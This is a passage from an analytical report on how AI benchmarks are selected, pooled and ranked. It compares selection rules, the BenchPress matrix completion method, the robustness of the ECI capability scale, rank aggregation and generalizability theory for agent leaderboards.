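Smola compared the rules in 32 combinations of matrix and number of selected benchmarks, using eleven matrices and selections of three, five and ten benchmarks. Facility location was significantly better than the principal-component rule in 17 combinations and never significantly worse. It was also never significantly worse than entropy, mutual information, average correlation or random choice. Explained variance beat it in six combinations, by at most 0.005. The matrices share some data, so these aren't 32 independent tests, but 17 wins and no losses would still be very unlikely if the rules were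 equally good.

The principal-component rule probably performs poorly because it treats every component as equally important. With five picks on MMLU, it is designed to span five components, although the last three together explain less than 10% of the variance. On sparser data, those small components also contain more estimation error. The rule did no better than random choice on the merged leaderboards or on Epoch AI's data. This result isn't evidence against PC1 as a capability score, because the rule uses components only to choose which tests to run, not to compute a pooled score.

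Mutual information fails for a related reason. On the merged matrix, its first pick is usually the overall score of Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark graded by a language model. According to the estimated correlations, the other benchmarks together explain 95% of the variance in that score. But that score alone predicts the others with an R² of only 0.17, compared with 0.53 for MMLU's astronomy subject. An earlier version of the paper recommended mutual information because it seemed to beat entropy when choosing only a few benchmarks. Smola withdrew that recommendation after finding that entropy's first pick was an exact tie decided by rounding errors.

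On the BenchPress matrix, no selection rule was significantly better than random choice. For the benchmarks chosen by explained variance, the estimated correlations implied an R² of 0.756, but the actual R² was −0.085. On MMLU, the predicted R² was 0.921 and the actual R² was 0.920. The difference comes from the amount of data. MMLU has about 310,000 scores from which to estimate 1,596 correlations, while the BenchPress matrix has about 1,375 scores for 1,176 correlations. With so few scores, the estimates are uncertain, and a rule that looks for high correlations will often find ones that are high by chance.

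When Smola kept only a tenth of the models in the merged matrix for training, the R² of facility location fell from 0.614 to 0.137, about the same as random choice. On MMLU, where a tenth is still more than 500 models, R² barely changed.

### Newer models and limited budgets

Random splits mix old and new models, but in practice a selection has to work for models that don't exist yet. Smola therefore also chose benchmarks using models from before a cutoff date and predicted the scores of later ones. On HELM Lite, a general set of language tests, he chose five benchmarks using 30 early models and predicted the scores of 61 later models. The R² was 0.718 for facility location, 0.586 for the principal-component rule and 0.382 for random choice. The three methods ranked the same on the Open LLM Leaderboard, with smaller gaps.

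These figures are inflated because the formula compares the prediction errors with the new models' distance from the old models' average. Suppose new models score, on average, two standard deviations above the old average and differ among themselves by half a standard deviation. Predicting the new average for every model gives an R² of 0.94 without any information about how the models differ. When Smola measured against the new models' own average instead, facility location's R² on HELM Lite fell to 0.371.

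In Epoch AI's data, new models score far above old ones, and the correction lowers R² sharply. With a cutoff of January 2025, facility location's R² fell from 0.635 to −0.963, and no rule scored above zero after the correction. The selected benchmarks showed that newer models were better, but not which newer models were better at what. The ranking of the rules also changed with the cutoff. Facility location scored far above explained variance at July 2024 (0.882 versus 0.286) but far below it at January 2026 (0.441 versus 0.719). These results are weak support for using a fixed short list of benchmarks to compare this year's leading models.

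Benchmarks also differ in size. MMLU subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions, so the work of running five subjects depends on which five are chosen. To limit the total number of questions, Smola changed the greedy algorithm to add the benchmark with the largest gain per question. With 1% of MMLU's questions, about 140, a model can complete only one of the smaller subjects. At that limit, the adjusted algorithm reached an R² of 0.836. Following the original algorithm's order and skipping subjects that were too large gave 0.373, and random choice gave 0.707.

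However, a much cruder method, taking the smallest subjects first, stayed within 0.01 of the adjusted algorithm at every budget Smola tried. Its advantage depends on many small benchmarks being as easy to run as one large one. When setting up each benchmark also used a fixed amount of the budget, the method fell further behind at the larger budgets, by up to 0.02 on MMLU.

### BenchPress and matrix completion

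Matrix completion is another way to predict the missing scores. It assumes that the full table follows a simple pattern, finds the pattern that best fits the known scores, and uses it to predict the rest. In a rank-2 pattern, each model and each benchmark has two numbers. The predicted score is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos apply a logit to percentage scores, standardise each benchmark and start from averages for the model and the benchmark. They then fit a rank-2 pattern to the remainder, which gives each model and each benchmark two numbers. The algorithm holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed and finds the models' numbers by regression, with a penalty on large values. It then holds the models' numbers fixed, updates the benchmarks' numbers and repeats.

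For 84 models and 133 benchmarks, this method uses 434 fitted numbers and 217 averages, while a full correlation matrix requires 8,778 correlations. This makes the method feasible with only 2,604 known scores. In tests on hidden scores, its median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points when predicting each benchmark's average.

They chose rank 2 because it had the lowest error when they hid known scores and tried different ranks. Rank 2 was also best for logit scores when they removed the 17 newest models from the training data and predicted each separately. Models may still have more than two abilities. With three quarters of the cells empty, a real but minor third factor could add more estimation error than information, and leaving it out would then lower the prediction error.

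A second check used blocks of the matrix with no missing scores. In a block of 11 models and seven benchmarks, one component explained 78% of the variance and two explained 91%. In another of 42 models and four benchmarks, the shares were 90% and 98%. Blocks this small have few possible components, so some of that concentration is automatic.

PC1 of the completed matrix gives every benchmark a weight of the same sign, ranging from 0.042 to 0.097, where equal weights would be 0.087. Its ranking of models is close to that of a plain average of their observed z-scores, with a rank correlation of 0.893. Missing scores distort plain averages and probably explain some of the remaining difference. The completion filled in 77% of the cells from a rank-2 pattern, which could have made PC1 look more uniform, but 131 of the 133 benchmarks also correlated positively with PC1 when the researchers used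 only observed scores.

The other component separates long-context and coding tests from web-search tasks and competition mathematics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher on it than the much stronger GPT-5.5, so it describes a model's relative strengths across these tests rather than its overall capability.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also compared BenchPress with the observational scaling method of Ruan and colleagues, which predicts each target from a few principal components. That method needs a dense block of scores. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave it the eight most common benchmarks and filled in the missing scores, its median error was 5.9 points, compared with 4.6 for BenchPress. When they filled in the entire matrix before extracting components, the error rose to 12.2 points.

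The comparison is more informative about missing data than about pooling versus selection. BenchPress also pools, since it estimates each model's position from all its available scores. Its advantage is using whichever scores a model has, while the component method discards everything outside the block or relies on filled-in values. The researchers add that the older method is better suited to predicting a much stronger model from weaker ones.

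BenchPress also works on other collections. On a matrix built from HELM, its median error was 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for predicting each benchmark's median score. On Every Eval Ever, a community collection with 653 models after filtering, its error was 2.9 points, compared with 7.0 for the median prediction. On an August 2026 update of BenchPress's own matrix, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the error was 4.4 points, almost the same as before the update.

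### How good are the five chosen benchmarks?

The five benchmarks that predicted the other scores with a median error of 3.93 points are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, the programming contest rating Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose them with a greedy search, and an exhaustive search through all 142,506 combinations of five from the 30 most promising candidates found the same set. A cheaper set of five had a median error of 4.55 points. Both sets predicted clearly better than random ones.

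The median error of 3.93 includes the scores on the five chosen benchmarks, which each count as an error of zero. If all 84 models had scores on all five, these would make up 16% of the cells, and 3.93 would be only about the 40th percentile of the errors on the scores BenchPress had to predict. The researchers also chose the five benchmarks using the same matrix on which they measured the error, and they warn against reading the result as an estimate for future models.

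They ran a stricter test on 27 models released between early and late 2025, using only older models as training data. They revealed some of each new model's scores at random and predicted the others. The median error was 9.2 points with one revealed score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Revealed scores again counted as errors of zero, which makes the errors look smaller for models with few scores. Ten scores were almost half of Grok 3 Beta's 21, and its error with ten revealed fell to 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 79 scores, and its error with ten revealed was still 5.7. This test also revealed scores at random, so it doesn't show how well the five chosen benchmarks would predict new models' other scores.

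Predicted scores are most useful for ranking models that are far apart. Among pairs of models whose true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, BenchPress put 92% in the right order. Among all pairs without ties, it ordered 84% correctly. The predictions typically identified 72% of the models in the top tenth of a benchmark's ranking.

Single predictions can also be far off. BenchPress needs an interval about 27 points wide to cover the true score 90% of the time. A second model partly identifies the more reliable predictions by estimating each one's likely error from how much different prediction methods disagree and how much data supports the cell. In the fifth of predictions with the lowest estimated error, the median error was 1.8 points.

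Removing every other benchmark in the target's category didn't significantly change the prediction error. For instance, scores on a maths benchmark were about as predictable without the other maths benchmarks. Removing all benchmarks that correlated with the target at 0.85 or more did increase the error, so the benchmarks that help predict a score can come from any subject. This fits the small gap between same-category and cross-category correlations in Epoch AI's data.

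Of the 132 benchmarks, 127 have at least one neighbour with a correlation above 0.85 or below −0.85, but this is less impressive because each pair needed only five shared models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks correlate beyond ±0.88 about 5% of the time, so a benchmark with a hundred such pairs would have around five close neighbours by chance. For example, GDPval, a test of office work, and WideSearch, a test of web search, correlate at 0.99 in the data across exactly five models.

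### How both results on BenchPress can be right

Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that a good choice of benchmarks clearly beats a random one on the BenchPress data, but Smola finds that it doesn't. Smola used an earlier version of the data, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. The version Zeng and Papailiopoulos used has 84 models, 133 benchmarks and about twice as many scores.

The two papers also measure error differently. One uses the median error, which doesn't depend on how large the worst errors are, while Smola uses R², which squares every error and so gives large ones more weight. Suppose guessing the average score on each of five benchmarks misses a model's score by 10 points every time, and a prediction method misses by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 25. The method's median error is 4 points instead of 10, but its squared errors add up to 679 instead of 500, so its R² is −0.36. A method can therefore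 beat the averages on most scores and still do worse than them by R².

The most important difference is how they tested the selection. Smola chose benchmarks without looking at the held-out models and scored only the predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose and tested their list on the same matrix and counted the scores on the chosen benchmarks as correct. A search through many candidate lists will find one that fits the quirks of 84 particular models, an advantage a random list doesn't have.

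The prediction method seems to matter less. When Smola replaced the regression with a form of matrix completion, the R² on the BenchPress data rose from 0.053 to 0.179 for benchmarks chosen by facility location. The R² for randomly chosen benchmarks also rose, from 0.120 to 0.193, and remained slightly higher.

Selection could still offer a substantial benefit on such data, since the 95% interval in Smola's result for facility location's advantage over random choice runs from −0.345 to 0.211. The five benchmarks from BenchPress summarize the matrix they came from well, but no one has tested whether they would beat five other popular benchmarks on next year's models.

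### Selecting questions instead of benchmarks

Evaluators can also save money by running only a few questions from each benchmark. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for estimating the full score from a few questions, using 19 benchmarks. A random sample of questions combined with a regression outperformed most of the methods that choose questions carefully. This resembles the MMLU result, where five random subjects were nearly as good as the best five. Choosing questions carefully adds little once a regression has been fitted to past models' answers and total scores.

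All the methods became much less accurate for models stronger than those used for fitting. Few of them then beat the simplest approach, averaging scores on a random sample of questions. The sample average is noisy, but it doesn't depend on new models resembling old ones. Zhang and colleagues propose a correction that combines the regression with the sample average, and it improved consistently but modestly on the sample average alone. They conclude that prediction fails for frontier models, where evaluators need it most.

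Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, combined selection with pooling. They collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks and fitted an IRT model in which one general ability affects every question and further abilities affect some of them. For a new model, the method uses the answers so far to pick the next question that most reduces the expected prediction error, which is also the aim of selecting by explained variance.

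After 16 questions, the method predicted the new model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points. With 128 questions, the error fell below 6, so using eight times as many questions reduced it by about one point. The version that modeled several abilities was more accurate than the one that modeled a single ability. Accounting for the length of questions and answers cut the text needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 tokens (units of text) to 22,000.

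This is much better than a short list of whole benchmarks could do with the same amount of testing, but the conditions were favourable. The 55 models used for fitting had answered every question in the other tasks, so those tasks were new only to the model under test. The split between old and new models was random, so the test didn't require predicting models stronger than any seen before, where Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell most. The main analysis also left out reasoning models.

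### Recovering scores and measuring capability

The criterion for a selection in all of these experiments is how well it predicts other test results. That is the right criterion for an evaluator who wants to fill in a scorecard without running every test. Measuring general capability accurately is a different goal, and it can favour a different method.

In the earlier example with four maths benchmarks and two others, PC1 explains 71% of the total variance in the six scores, while the average of one maths benchmark and the two others explains only 61%. Yet that average is the better measure of the general factor, because PC1 is weighted towards maths.

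Selection rules can share this bias. If facility location selects three of the six benchmarks, it picks one maths benchmark and both non-maths benchmarks, which is also the best combination for measuring the general factor. If it selects only one, it picks a maths benchmark, because that covers three near-copies. It would do this even if one of the non-maths benchmarks had a loading of 0.8 on the general factor instead of 0.7. The general factor would then account for 49% of the variance in the selected maths benchmark, compared with 64% in the rejected one.

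A selection that covers the current benchmarks well can still fail to predict new kinds of tests. Smola removed one group of related benchmarks at a time, chose five from the remainder and used them to predict the missing group. On the merged leaderboards, benchmarks chosen by facility location had an R² of 0.284, and randomly chosen ones had 0.283. The two were also close on MTEB, at 0.668 and 0.676. Careful selection kept a small but significant lead only on MMLU and on a larger set of tests that includes it, where the groups have a strong common factor.

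The R² on MTEB rose to 0.707 when some models' scores on the missing group guided the selection, with the benchmarks still chosen from outside that group. An evaluator can do this only once enough models have scores on the new tests.

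## What changes when benchmarks are dropped or added

Removing a benchmark can change the pooled score even when its results are easy to predict from the others. An analyst can test robustness directly by dropping or adding benchmarks, recomputing the pooled scores and comparing them with the originals.

### Random subsets of the ECI's benchmarks

Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times, each time randomly dropping some benchmarks, refitting the scale and measuring how fast capabilities improved. The median trend was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. With all 38 benchmarks, the trend was 0.55, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67 that reflects how much individual models scatter around the line. The choice of benchmarks therefore added about as much uncertainty to the trend as the scatter among models did.

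How reassuring this is depends on how many benchmarks each refit left out, which the paper doesn't state. For a plain average, randomly dropping a share d of the tests makes the result vary

√(d ÷ (1 − d))

times as much as drawing a completely new set of the same size would. If the researchers dropped half the benchmarks, the ratio is 1, and the range of 0.43 to 0.64 is about right for a new set. If they dropped a tenth, the ratio is a third, and a new set could give anything from about 0.2 to 0.84 units a year. The ECI is more complicated than an average, so these figures are only a guide.

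The check also covers only the trend, which can stay steady while individual models' scores change. If a refit raised one model's score by 0.05 units, the slope of a trend line between it and a model released two and a half years earlier would change by only 0.02 units a year. But o3, Grok 4 and o4-mini had estimated capabilities of 2.51, 2.51 and 2.47, so the same increase would move o4-mini from last to first among the three.

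### Benchmarks that developers report

Developers might train their models for the benchmarks they report scores on, or report only the flattering scores. To look for this, Ho and colleagues compared two groups of benchmarks created since 2024: nine on which at least one of eight leading developers had reported a score, and ten on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks.

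The gap equals 2.6 months of progress at 0.55 units a year, or 2.1 months at the faster pace after April 2024, which is close to the sixth of a year that the paper gives. The researchers then split the benchmarks at random to see how large a gap chance would produce. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark fixed the scale, so random splits often produced gaps as large as the observed one.

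This is weak evidence against gaming, because the test could miss a fairly large effect. If the random gaps follow a bell curve, the average p-value of 0.22 implies that a gap had to be at least about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to be statistically significant. The random splits also show that estimates of the same models' average level from two sets of about ten benchmarks can easily differ by two or three months.

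### The same method on different tables

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's ECI code for internal use. Its version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores cannot be compared directly with public ECI scores because few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones.

The estimated difficulty of the internal tests depends on the few models that took both public and internal tests. If those models happen to be unusually good at the internal tests, the fit will underestimate how hard those tests are and underrate other models that depend on them. The error would shift two Claude models with the same internal tests together, so their order could still be reliable, but a comparison with a rival that has only public scores would not be.

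Even scales built from much the same data can rank models differently. *The Price of Intelligence* fits its own capability scale to scores on 64 benchmarks from Epoch AI's database. Across 504 models, this scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ECI, but a model's rank still typically differs by about 54 places (the root mean square) between the two. The two scales use different rules for choosing models and scores, and make different assumptions about noise.

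Adding people to the table creates a harder problem, because no single scale can reproduce both their pattern of scores and that of many models. Most people solve ARC-AGI's visual puzzles almost perfectly but score near chance on difficult science questions, while many models do the opposite. A Bayesian variant of the ECI from 2026 uses four axes: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. With only 6% of the cells filled, repeated fits found different axes until the analysts added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently on the agent axis, although all ten fitted the scores equally well. Extra axes can describe differences that one number cannot, but they make the result depend more on assumptions when data are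 scarce.

### The same order with different gaps

*The Price of Intelligence* shows why a stable ranking isn't enough for every purpose. It estimates how fast the price of AI services falls when capability is held constant, using the regression

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

Here β is the price gradient, which measures how much more a more capable model costs. The month effects trace the price of a given capability over time. From one month to the next, they change by

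change in average log price − β × change in average capability

The calculation therefore uses the distances between models as well as their order. Suppose three models cost $1, $2 and $4, and one scale puts them at 0, 1 and 2, so each point of capability doubles the price. Another scale keeps the same order but puts them at 0, 2 and 4, so each point raises the price by 41%. If the average model later improves by 1.5 points while the average price stays the same, the estimated price of a given capability falls by 65% on the first scale and 41% on the second.

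Removing suspect benchmarks also barely changed the ranking of models. Ten benchmarks link the paper's older and newer models, and nine had enough data to test whether they behaved differently for models from different years. Six did, even after accounting for the models' capability. One possible reason is contamination, where test questions leak into training data. After the scale was refitted without those six, the order of 496 models had a rank correlation of 0.998 with the original order, a typical difference of about nine places.

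The estimated fall in prices changed much more. The table shows the annual fall in the log price between January 2025 and July 2026 under three ways of handling uncertainty in models' capabilities. The last column gives the difference and its 95% interval.

| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten linking benchmarks | Without the six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from each model's plausible range | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
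| Imprecise estimates pulled towards the average of models from the same month | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Best estimates used as if exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

In the last row, prices fall by 59% a year with all ten benchmarks and by 32% without the six. Average capability rises by about the same amount either way, 1.48 standard deviations with the six and 1.55 without. But the price gradient drops from 1.00 to 0.48, so the same improvement counts for about half as much.

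The first row is the treatment chosen in advance, and its interval includes zero. That method makes the gradient look flatter, especially where it is steepest, and hides part of any change. The paper doesn't establish which set of benchmarks is correct. Models from different years differ in more than their exposure to test questions, so some of the six benchmarks may be sound. Two scales with a rank correlation near 1 can still show changes of different sizes.

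### Counting one skill twice

Rankings can change a lot when a pool contains nearly duplicate benchmarks. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, examined 51 models on 12 benchmarks for robotics and other AI that deals with the physical world. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.487, but it was 0.88 between EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which ask about objects in images, and 0.86 between Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, which ask a model to point to a location.

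The researchers averaged each pair into a single column and ranked the models again. This reduced the total from twelve columns to ten, and the number for pointing from two to one. Of the 51 models, 22 moved by at least three places. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robots, dropped eight places, while the general-purpose GPT-4o gained nine.

The wide spread of the pointing scores probably amplified the effect. Their standard deviations are 18.1 and 19.8 points, compared with 8.0 and 6.1 for the other pair. If the average uses raw percentages, as the paper's description suggests, a model one standard deviation above the mean on both pointing tests gains 3.2 points in the full average and 1.9 after the merger. A lead of one standard deviation on both EmbSpatial and CV-Bench adds only 1.2 points before the merger and 0.7 after. Standardising the columns first would remove the advantage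 from the wider spread, but not the double counting.

A further check supports merging these pairs. Navasardyan and Davtyan estimated general capability from nine other benchmarks and removed its influence from the robotics scores. The average correlation between those scores fell to 0.25, but the two benchmarks in each pair still correlated at about 0.8. Each pair therefore shares something more specific than general capability, as the maths benchmarks do in the six-test example. The correlation between EmbSpatial and ERQA, a test of planning for robots, fell from 0.73 to 0.20, so these two correlate mostly because both reflect general capability.

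The researchers also selected a short list. At each step they added the benchmark with the highest value of

g × (1 − R²)

where g is the Gini coefficient of the scores, a measure of inequality, and R² is the share of the benchmark's variance that the tests already on the list explain. The first four picks collected 78.5% of the total value of all twelve. That percentage describes how well the list meets the researchers' own criterion, not how accurately it measures capability.

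The criterion has two drawbacks for measuring general capability. The Gini coefficient measures the differences between models' scores relative to the average score, so it favours hard tests. Where2Place has a wider spread than RefSpatial-Bench but a lower Gini coefficient, because its average score is higher (42 versus 30). The other factor, 1 − R², favours benchmarks that the rest of the suite predicts poorly, as the entropy rule does, even when the cause is only noise. One of the four picks, the visual test BLINK, is such a benchmark.

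Navasardyan and Davtyan have both a PC1 of all twelve benchmarks and a ranking based on four, but they don't test which better estimates a common capability when the benchmarks change. Neither do Ho and colleagues or *The Price of Intelligence*. The reliability formula provides a rough expectation, because it also gives the correlation between the averages of two separate sets of interchangeable tests. If the average correlation between tests is 0.487, the averages of two sets of four would correlate at 0.79, and those of two sets of twelve at 0.92. That favours the larger pool, although four well-chosen benchmarks could narrow the gap by covering each skill only once.

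### Pooling ranks instead of scores

Another way to limit the influence of a benchmark with widely spread scores is to combine rankings instead of scores. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) proposed this for language benchmarks in *What are the best systems?*. Their ideal was the Kemeny consensus, the overall ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the rankings on individual tasks. Because it is slow to compute, they approximated it with a Borda count, which adds up each model's ranks across tasks.

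One robustness test compared rankings from random subsets of tasks, 100 for each subset size, with the ranking from all tasks. The data included 105 systems on GLUE, a suite of nine language tasks, and 24 systems on its successor, SuperGLUE. Dropping tasks consistently changed the Borda ranking less than it changed the ranking by average score. The difference was clearest when between a quarter and three quarters of the tasks were kept.

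This experiment compared each method only with itself, so it measures stability, and a stable method could still be wrong. Colombo and colleagues tested accuracy in a simulation where they knew the true order of 20 systems and reversed it on some of the 20 tasks. Averaging scores produced a badly wrong ranking after as few as two reversals, while ranking the systems within each task and then combining those rankings withstood about ten.

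The simulation put averages at a particular disadvantage, though, because neighbouring systems differed by one point on a reversed task but could differ by much less on a genuine one. If they differ by 0.1 points on each genuine task, two reversed tasks lower the better system's total by 2 points, while the other 18 raise it by only 1.8. Standardising the scores would remove much of this disadvantage.

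Ranks also discard how large each lead is. In the invented table at the start, C leads B by 20 points in Maths and trails by 5 in Science, but a Borda count treats the two results as equal and opposite. A lead that could be mostly noise counts as much as a clear one. Ranks can't show whether progress is accelerating, either.

### How a new model can reorder two others

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) explains another drawback of a Borda count by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. In one of its examples, nine tasks rank three models, four in the order 1, 2, 3; three in the order 2, 3, 1; and two in the order 3, 1, 2. A model earns a win each time it beats another on a task, and ranking models by wins gives the same result as a Borda count. The example then adds a fourth model, and the original three keep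 their relative order on every task.

| Model | Wins among three models | Wins among four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 10 | 19 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | – | 10 |

Adding a new model breaks the tie between models 1 and 2 and puts model 2 ahead, although neither has a new score. On three tasks the new model finishes below model 2 and above model 1, which gives model 2 three extra wins. On the other six it finishes below both, so both gain equally. In general, a new model changes the gap between two others only through the tasks where it finishes between them. (The paper gives model 1 a total of 17 wins in the second case, but the paper's rankings add up to 16.)

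With real data, adding a model can reverse the order of two others as well as break a tie. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 language models on history questions from MMLU by their average rank for accuracy, speed and output length. Claude 3 Opus came third. When they added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all the others but faster than Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Opus fell behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

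Comparing models two at a time avoids this problem. Pairwise majority ranks model A above model B if A wins on more tasks, whatever other models are in the table. But the results can form a circle. In the nine-task example, model 1 beats model 2 by six tasks to three, model 2 beats model 3 by seven to two, and model 3 beats model 1 by five to four. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent overall ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, preventing any one voter from controlling the result, and making the order of two candidates depend only on how voters rank those two.

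The theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but real rankings are often more orderly. Gordienko and colleagues applied pairwise majority to small groups of models. With three measures of accuracy as the voters, it always produced a consistent ranking. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it did so 81% of the time. Capability benchmarks probably fall between these cases, since they usually agree with each other more than accuracy and efficiency do but less than three measures of accuracy do. An analyst can therefore try pairwise majority first and check the result for circles.

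### Diversity and stability

Averages of raw scores don't depend on which other models are in the table, but two models can still swap places in the average when their order on each test stays the same. Suppose model A leads B by 6 points on one test and trails by 4 on another, so A has the higher average. If errors in the answer key halve the gaps between models on the first test, A's lead there shrinks to 3 points and B has the higher average.

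Zhang and Hardt looked for the most damaging changes of this kind in seven suites that average scores and eleven that pool ranks. They added random errors to the answer keys in the first group and weaker models in the second. They then compared the largest change they could cause in each suite's overall ranking with the suite's diversity, which runs from 0 when all tasks rank the models identically to 1 when the rankings have nothing in common. More diverse suites were more sensitive to these changes. No suite had a better trade-off between diversity and stability than the straight line between a suite that repeats one task, which is perfectly stable but covers only one skill, and a suite of random rankings.

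Because the researchers searched for the worst case, their results don't show how much a typical change of tests would matter. The trade-off does help to explain why some pools are more robust than others. With n tasks and an average rank correlation of r, diversity on their scale is

(1 − r) × (n − 1) ÷ n

This value is 0.47 for the 12 robotics benchmarks, where r is 0.487, and about 0.25 for Epoch AI's 17 benchmarks, using the median correlation of 0.73. Merging or dropping tests should therefore disturb a robotics ranking more than one based on Epoch AI's set. The extra stability of the Epoch AI ranking comes partly from measuring fewer distinct things, so it isn't evidence that the set covers the right skills.

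## Splitting the error into its sources

Refitting a scale with different benchmarks shows how far a ranking moves, but not why. The ranking may move because each benchmark has too few tasks, because some models are unusually good at particular benchmarks, or because the results depend on the software around the model. Generalizability theory estimates how much error comes from each source, so an evaluator can see what to add. Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced it in 1963 for educational tests. *Medical education assessment* (Tavakol and Brennan, 2013), for example, separates the influence of the examiner, the patient and the case on a student's mark in a clinical exam.

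### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

Models B and C from the invented table are enough to show the idea. Each of their scores in Maths and Science is the sum of four parts:

| | Overall average | Model | Benchmark | Interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, Maths | 48.75 | −3.75 | +1.25 | −6.25 | 40 |
| B, Science | 48.75 | −3.75 | −1.25 | +6.25 | 50 |
| C, Maths | 48.75 | +3.75 | +1.25 | +6.25 | 60 |
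| C, Science | 48.75 | +3.75 | −1.25 | −6.25 | 45 |

The model effect is the difference between a model's average score and the overall average, and the benchmark effect is the same difference for a benchmark. The interaction is the remaining advantage or disadvantage that one model has on one benchmark.

The benchmark effect shifts both models equally, so only the interaction can change their order. Here the interaction is larger than the model effect, so B scores higher than C in Science although C has the higher average. This holds only if both models take the same tests.

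Shared shifts matter when a decision depends on the score itself, for example when a company will deploy only models that solve 80% of the tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy et al.) found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks where it compared the two, and that score reliability was near zero on several.

The analyst also has to decide which conditions the conclusion should cover. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) calls a condition fixed if the conclusion concerns only the versions tested, and random if those versions are a sample from a larger set. C's advantage in Maths is part of what is being measured if the benchmarks are fixed, but it is an error if they are random, because other benchmarks would not have given C the same advantage. The list of benchmarks is considered fixed when assessing precision and random when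 assessing robustness to test choice.

### The formula for a pooled leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues applied the theory to AI agents. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. The team analysed 30,859 runs, each an attempt by one model with one scaffold at one task. Of these, 29,923 came from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and covered 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks in areas such as web browsing, software engineering and customer service. The rest came from 13 benchmarks in the Harbor Index, a small collection of difficult agent tasks.

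A run either succeeds or fails, so the researchers modelled the log-odds of success as a sum of effects for the model, scaffold, benchmark and task, plus their interactions. In the HAL data, lasting differences between models accounted for only about 3% of the variance in single results. The difficulty of benchmarks and tasks accounted for about 60%, but that part cancels out of comparisons between models when they all take the same tests.

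With b benchmarks, t tasks on each and s scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

V_M ÷ (V_M + V_MB ÷ b + V_MS ÷ s + V_MBS ÷ (b × s) + V_MT ÷ (b × t) + V_e ÷ (b × t × s))

Each V is a variance. The values below are the squares of the standard deviations that Hardy and colleagues estimated for HAL.

| Source | Symbol | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | V_M | 0.61 |
| Model × benchmark | V_MB | 0.27 |
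| Model × scaffold | V_MS | 0.13 |
| Model × benchmark × scaffold | V_MBS | 0.30 |
| Model × task | V_MT | 0.77 |
| Remaining noise in a single run | V_e | 3.29 |

With a model variance of 0.61, a model one standard deviation above average would solve about 69% of the tasks that an average model has a 50% chance of solving.

Single-run noise has by far the largest variance, but it is the easiest to reduce because the formula divides that variance by the total number of runs. Adding tasks makes the estimate more precise, but it shrinks only the two terms that contain t. Making the estimate more robust requires more benchmarks, because only they reduce the model-by-benchmark term.

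### The same tasks on one, three and nine benchmarks

Suppose an evaluator can afford N tasks in total, so that t = N ÷ b. The error then becomes

V_MS ÷ s + (V_MB + V_MBS ÷ s) ÷ b + (V_MT + V_e ÷ s) ÷ N

Only the middle part depends on the number of benchmarks, and it falls as b rises. A fixed number of tasks therefore gives a more reliable ranking when the evaluator spreads it over more benchmarks. With 450 tasks and one scaffold, the HAL variances give these results:

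| Benchmarks | Tasks on each | Error from tasks | Error from benchmarks | Error from the scaffold | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 0.009 | 0.573 | 0.130 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 150 | 0.009 | 0.191 | 0.130 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 50 | 0.009 | 0.064 | 0.130 | 0.75 |

The error from tasks depends only on their total number, so precision is the same in all three rows. If the ranking had to hold only for the chosen benchmarks and scaffold, its reliability would be 0.99 in each row. If it had to hold for benchmarks of this kind in general, using one benchmark would give a reliability of 0.46, and adding unlimited tasks to that benchmark would raise it by less than 0.01. Spreading just 45 tasks over nine benchmarks would give 0.68.

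Hardy and colleagues report almost the same gain in reliability, from about 0.44 on one benchmark to 0.75 on nine. Their figures differ slightly because they calculate reliability for many plausible sets of variances and take the median. The Harbor Index data showed a similar pattern, but had only a few tasks per benchmark.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every model takes the same tasks with the same scaffolds, and each benchmark has the same number of tasks.
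- A new benchmark separates models about as well as the existing ones do.
- A model's advantages on different benchmarks are unrelated, apart from its general level.
- Setting up another benchmark costs nothing.

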